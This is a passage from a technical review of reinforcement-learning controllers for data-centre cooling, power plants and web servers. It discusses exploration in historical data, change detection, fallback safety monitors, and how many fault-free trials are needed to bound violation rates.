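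The margin based on the networks' disagreement may not help here, because all ten networks learned from the same records and can agree on a prediction that has just become wrong. Luo and colleagues average how well BCOOLER met each limit over a whole trial, so their results don't show what happened in the hours after a recalibration.

### What a steady controller's records leave out

BCOOLER's training exposed a related problem with historical data. The conventional controller had used many of the same settings throughout, so the networks learned to predict energy use with low overall error while ignoring the effects of actions. Luo and colleagues found the fault by testing individual relationships, such as whether predicted energy use changed correctly when they raised a chiller's temperature setting by half a degree. They eventually trained only on BCOOLER's own data, although they had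 about ten times as much from the conventional controller.

An earlier Google experiment had reached a similar result. *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Lu and colleagues, 2018) compared two models of a large server floor, one trained on three hours of deliberate exploration and the other on a week of ordinary operation. Each model then controlled the floor for about a day. When temperature and pressure were close to their targets, the controller with the exploration model cost 110 units to run, compared with 118 for the other, even though the second model had 56 times as much data.

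To explore, Lazic and colleagues moved each fan and valve at random in small steps, within a range that past operation had shown to be safe. They also used the median of each group of neighbouring sensors, so that one failed sensor would have little effect. For example, if two of three thermometers read 24 and the third reads 75.2, the median is still 24.

These results support the earlier point that a controller that always holds u = 0.5 can't detect whether full cooling still works, but they don't show how to explore after a fault. A range that was safe with a healthy chiller may be unsafe with a weak one, and Lazic and colleagues did not study long-term drift.

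### Hardware tests outside cooling

The grid-frequency and fusion results described earlier came from simulations, but DeepThermal, an industrial system that controls combustion in thermal power plants, has run on real equipment. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) explains that it learns entirely from past operating data and treats the task as a constrained Markov decision process. The experiments lasted 1 to 1.5 hours, which is long enough to test the policy under one set of conditions but too short to include seasonal change, maintenance or gradual wear.

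Robots have been tested under more varied changes. Kumar and colleagues tested a four-legged robot outdoors, and Iten and colleagues tested a radio-controlled car on parking. Both sets of tests show that adaptation can work outside a simulator, but they measured task success, not time outside a safe operating band.

### Web servers under recorded traffic

Computer systems offer another way to test abrupt changes, because their operators keep detailed records of demand. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Time-Varying Systems*, Hamadanian, Schwarzkopf and colleagues (2022) used recorded requests to a large web company but simulated the servers that processed them.

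In the main test, a program called a proxy sends each request to the server with the shortest queue. One job in ten takes ten times as long as it should. If a reply doesn't arrive within a chosen time, the proxy sends a copy of the request to another server and uses whichever answer comes first. A shorter waiting time speeds up more slow requests but creates more copies. If the servers are 60% busy without copies, duplicating every request would take 120% of their capacity, so the queues would keep growing.

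Every half second, the policy chooses one of six waiting times between 3 and 300 milliseconds, or no copying. Its goal is to minimise the *tail latency*, here the response time that 95% of requests do not exceed. The best choice depends on the traffic, so a policy that works in a quiet hour can overload the servers in a busy one.

Hamadanian and colleagues combine four components:

- An *environment detector* identifies the current type of traffic from how often requests arrive and how much work they need.
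- Each type has its own expert policy, so learning about busy traffic doesn't overwrite what the system learned about quiet traffic.
- The system explores once when it meets a new type of traffic, then relies on what it learned.
- A safety monitor stops all copying when any queue exceeds 50 requests, and returns control to the policy when every queue is below 3.

The gap between 50 and 3 stops control from switching back and forth. In a demonstration, tail latency stayed bounded during training with the safety monitor but could grow without limit when the monitor was absent. The monitor works because the queues empty once the copying stops. If ordinary requests alone exceeded the servers' capacity, stopping the copies wouldn't be enough, just as full cooling isn't enough at k = 0.8.

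The monitor also acts only after a queue has passed 50, so the handover would have to come earlier if 50 were a hard limit. The researchers report latency but not how often or for how long queues exceeded 50.

Separate experts helped most when each type of traffic lasted about as long as training took. In that case, a single policy forgot earlier types, even when it received the traffic measurements as input. When the types alternated much faster, the training data always contained a mixture, and a single policy with those measurements did as well as the experts. The experts performed just as well when the detector was wrong 10% of the time.

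Training one policy on stored data was less reliable, and no storage method did well in all three test schedules. A small store lost the data from earlier traffic, while a large one contained too few examples of a new type of traffic. When the two were combined, the policy handled new traffic well but got worse at handling a type that had been absent for a long time.

The next test used traffic that changed as it had in the original recordings. On a 24-hour recording with mostly gradual changes, the four-part system had 22% better tail latency on average than a single policy, and up to twice as good. It also did better on a recording with frequent, abrupt changes. The single policy was tuned mainly to busy periods, when delays and therefore penalties were far larger, and did worse in quiet ones.

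A second application, video streaming, is weaker evidence about real conditions because the network speeds were artificial. The system controls the amount of video waiting in the viewer's player. If the player holds eight seconds of video and the next segment is 20 megabits, the segment arrives after four seconds at 5 megabits a second, but at 2 megabits a second it takes ten, so playback stops for two seconds. The learner at first controlled only decisions that couldn't do much harm and gained control of riskier ones as it improved. Separate experts performed almost as well as policies that knew the type of user in advance. The score combined picture quality, changes in quality and pauses, so it doesn't show how long playback stopped.

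### Why a general change detector failed

Hamadanian and colleagues compared their environment detector with MBCD, a leading method that needs no knowledge of the application. MBCD learns to predict how the system will respond and registers a new regime when its predictions are consistently wrong. With its standard settings, it created hundreds of models. Even after the researchers adjusted it to create about as many models as their own method, it failed to separate the types of traffic.

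Web traffic violated the assumptions behind MBCD. Individual responses varied so much that a large prediction error was weak evidence of a change. In the gradual recording, there was often no clear boundary between regimes. In the abrupt recording, the next change could come before MBCD had collected enough data about the last one, and it then started new models more or less at random.

The successful detector had an easier task because it measured the cause of the change, the incoming traffic, instead of inferring it from the system's behaviour. A power meter likewise measures the server room's heat load, but a controller would still have to infer a weak chiller from its effects.

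The comparison also favoured the four-part system in two ways. Its detector for the real recordings used clusters fitted to those same recordings, whereas a live system would have to learn them from earlier data. MBCD used a different learning algorithm, which may explain part of its poor latency. MBCD's failure to separate the traffic is clearer evidence against it, but a test of one general detector on two recordings doesn't show that all such detectors fail on real systems.

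More recent work has found similar weaknesses. *OOD-RL-Bench* and Gerogiannis and colleagues' analysis of MASTER both found slow alarms, but in simulations or theory. On Jadhav and colleagues' recordings from real robot arms, which are closer to field evidence, a fixed monitor did little better than chance after a change.

Detection can work much better when designers know what may change. BAPR was highly accurate on a simulated robot, but it needed a full list of regimes and labelled training data. Most of its errors came just after a switch between regimes.

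### How much can a clean record prove?

Suppose each change has the same probability p of causing a violation, independently of the others. The probability of n changes without a violation is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the largest p that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n when n is large.

Ten changes without a violation are therefore consistent with a violation rate of up to 26%, and a single change without one is consistent with a rate of up to 95%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 changes without a violation, or about 470 changes if one violation occurs.

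The table compares these requirements with the main trials.

| Trial | Quantity and limit | Time outside the limit | Changes described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble and Gao | data-centre cooling; limits not published | not given | seasons |
| Lazic and colleagues | cold-aisle temperature and air pressure, held near targets | not given | server load, temperature of incoming water |
| Meta | 18–30 °C, 13–80% humidity | none for temperature | weather, server load |
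| Luo and colleagues | 24 measured limits, including water at 45 °F or below | some, at a rate similar to the conventional controller's | weather, demand, sensor recalibration, several software updates |
| Zhan and colleagues | cold aisle below 25 °C | none | server load |
| Hamadanian and colleagues | server queues, with a safeguard at 50 requests | not given | recorded web traffic |

None of these trials reports outcomes for anywhere near 300 separate equipment or sensor faults. The BCOOLER trial included the most relevant changes, but it also had some failures, so the 3/n formula doesn't apply to it. The web recordings contain many traffic changes, but changes within one day of data from one company are hardly independent.

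A similar calculation applies to operating time. With no violations in 2,000 hours, the 95% upper bound is 3/2,000 per hour, or about 13 a year. This assumes that violations occur at a constant rate and that future conditions resemble those in the trial. Showing a rate below one a year would take three years without a violation. Even then, if no chiller fault had occurred in that time, the result would provide little evidence of how the controller would handle one.

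Field data on faults accumulate slowly. A site with one relevant fault a month would need 25 years to collect 300. A hundred such sites could do it in three months, but only if their faults were independent. A faulty software update that reaches all hundred sites on the same day is closer to one test than to a hundred. The faults must also be of the type being studied, since 300 clean recoveries from a weak chiller don't show whether a controller can handle temperature readings that switch to Fahrenheit.

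Deliberate tests on experimental hardware would be faster. The tests in Zhan and colleagues' small server room lasted six hours each, and 333 tests of that length would fit into 2,000 hours. Researchers could weaken the chiller, freeze a sensor or change its units at different temperatures and loads, which no commercial operator would allow in a working data centre.

Such tests should also record how often the fallback controller takes over. Suppose it takes over in 30 of 300 changes and always succeeds. The complete system then has a violation rate of at most about 1%. But the fallback has been tested only 30 times, so it could fail almost 10% of the times it is needed. If retraining produces a policy that needs the fallback after half of all changes, the bound for the complete system rises to nearly 5%. BCOOLER retrained every day, so even a long record without violations would have come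 from many slightly different policies.
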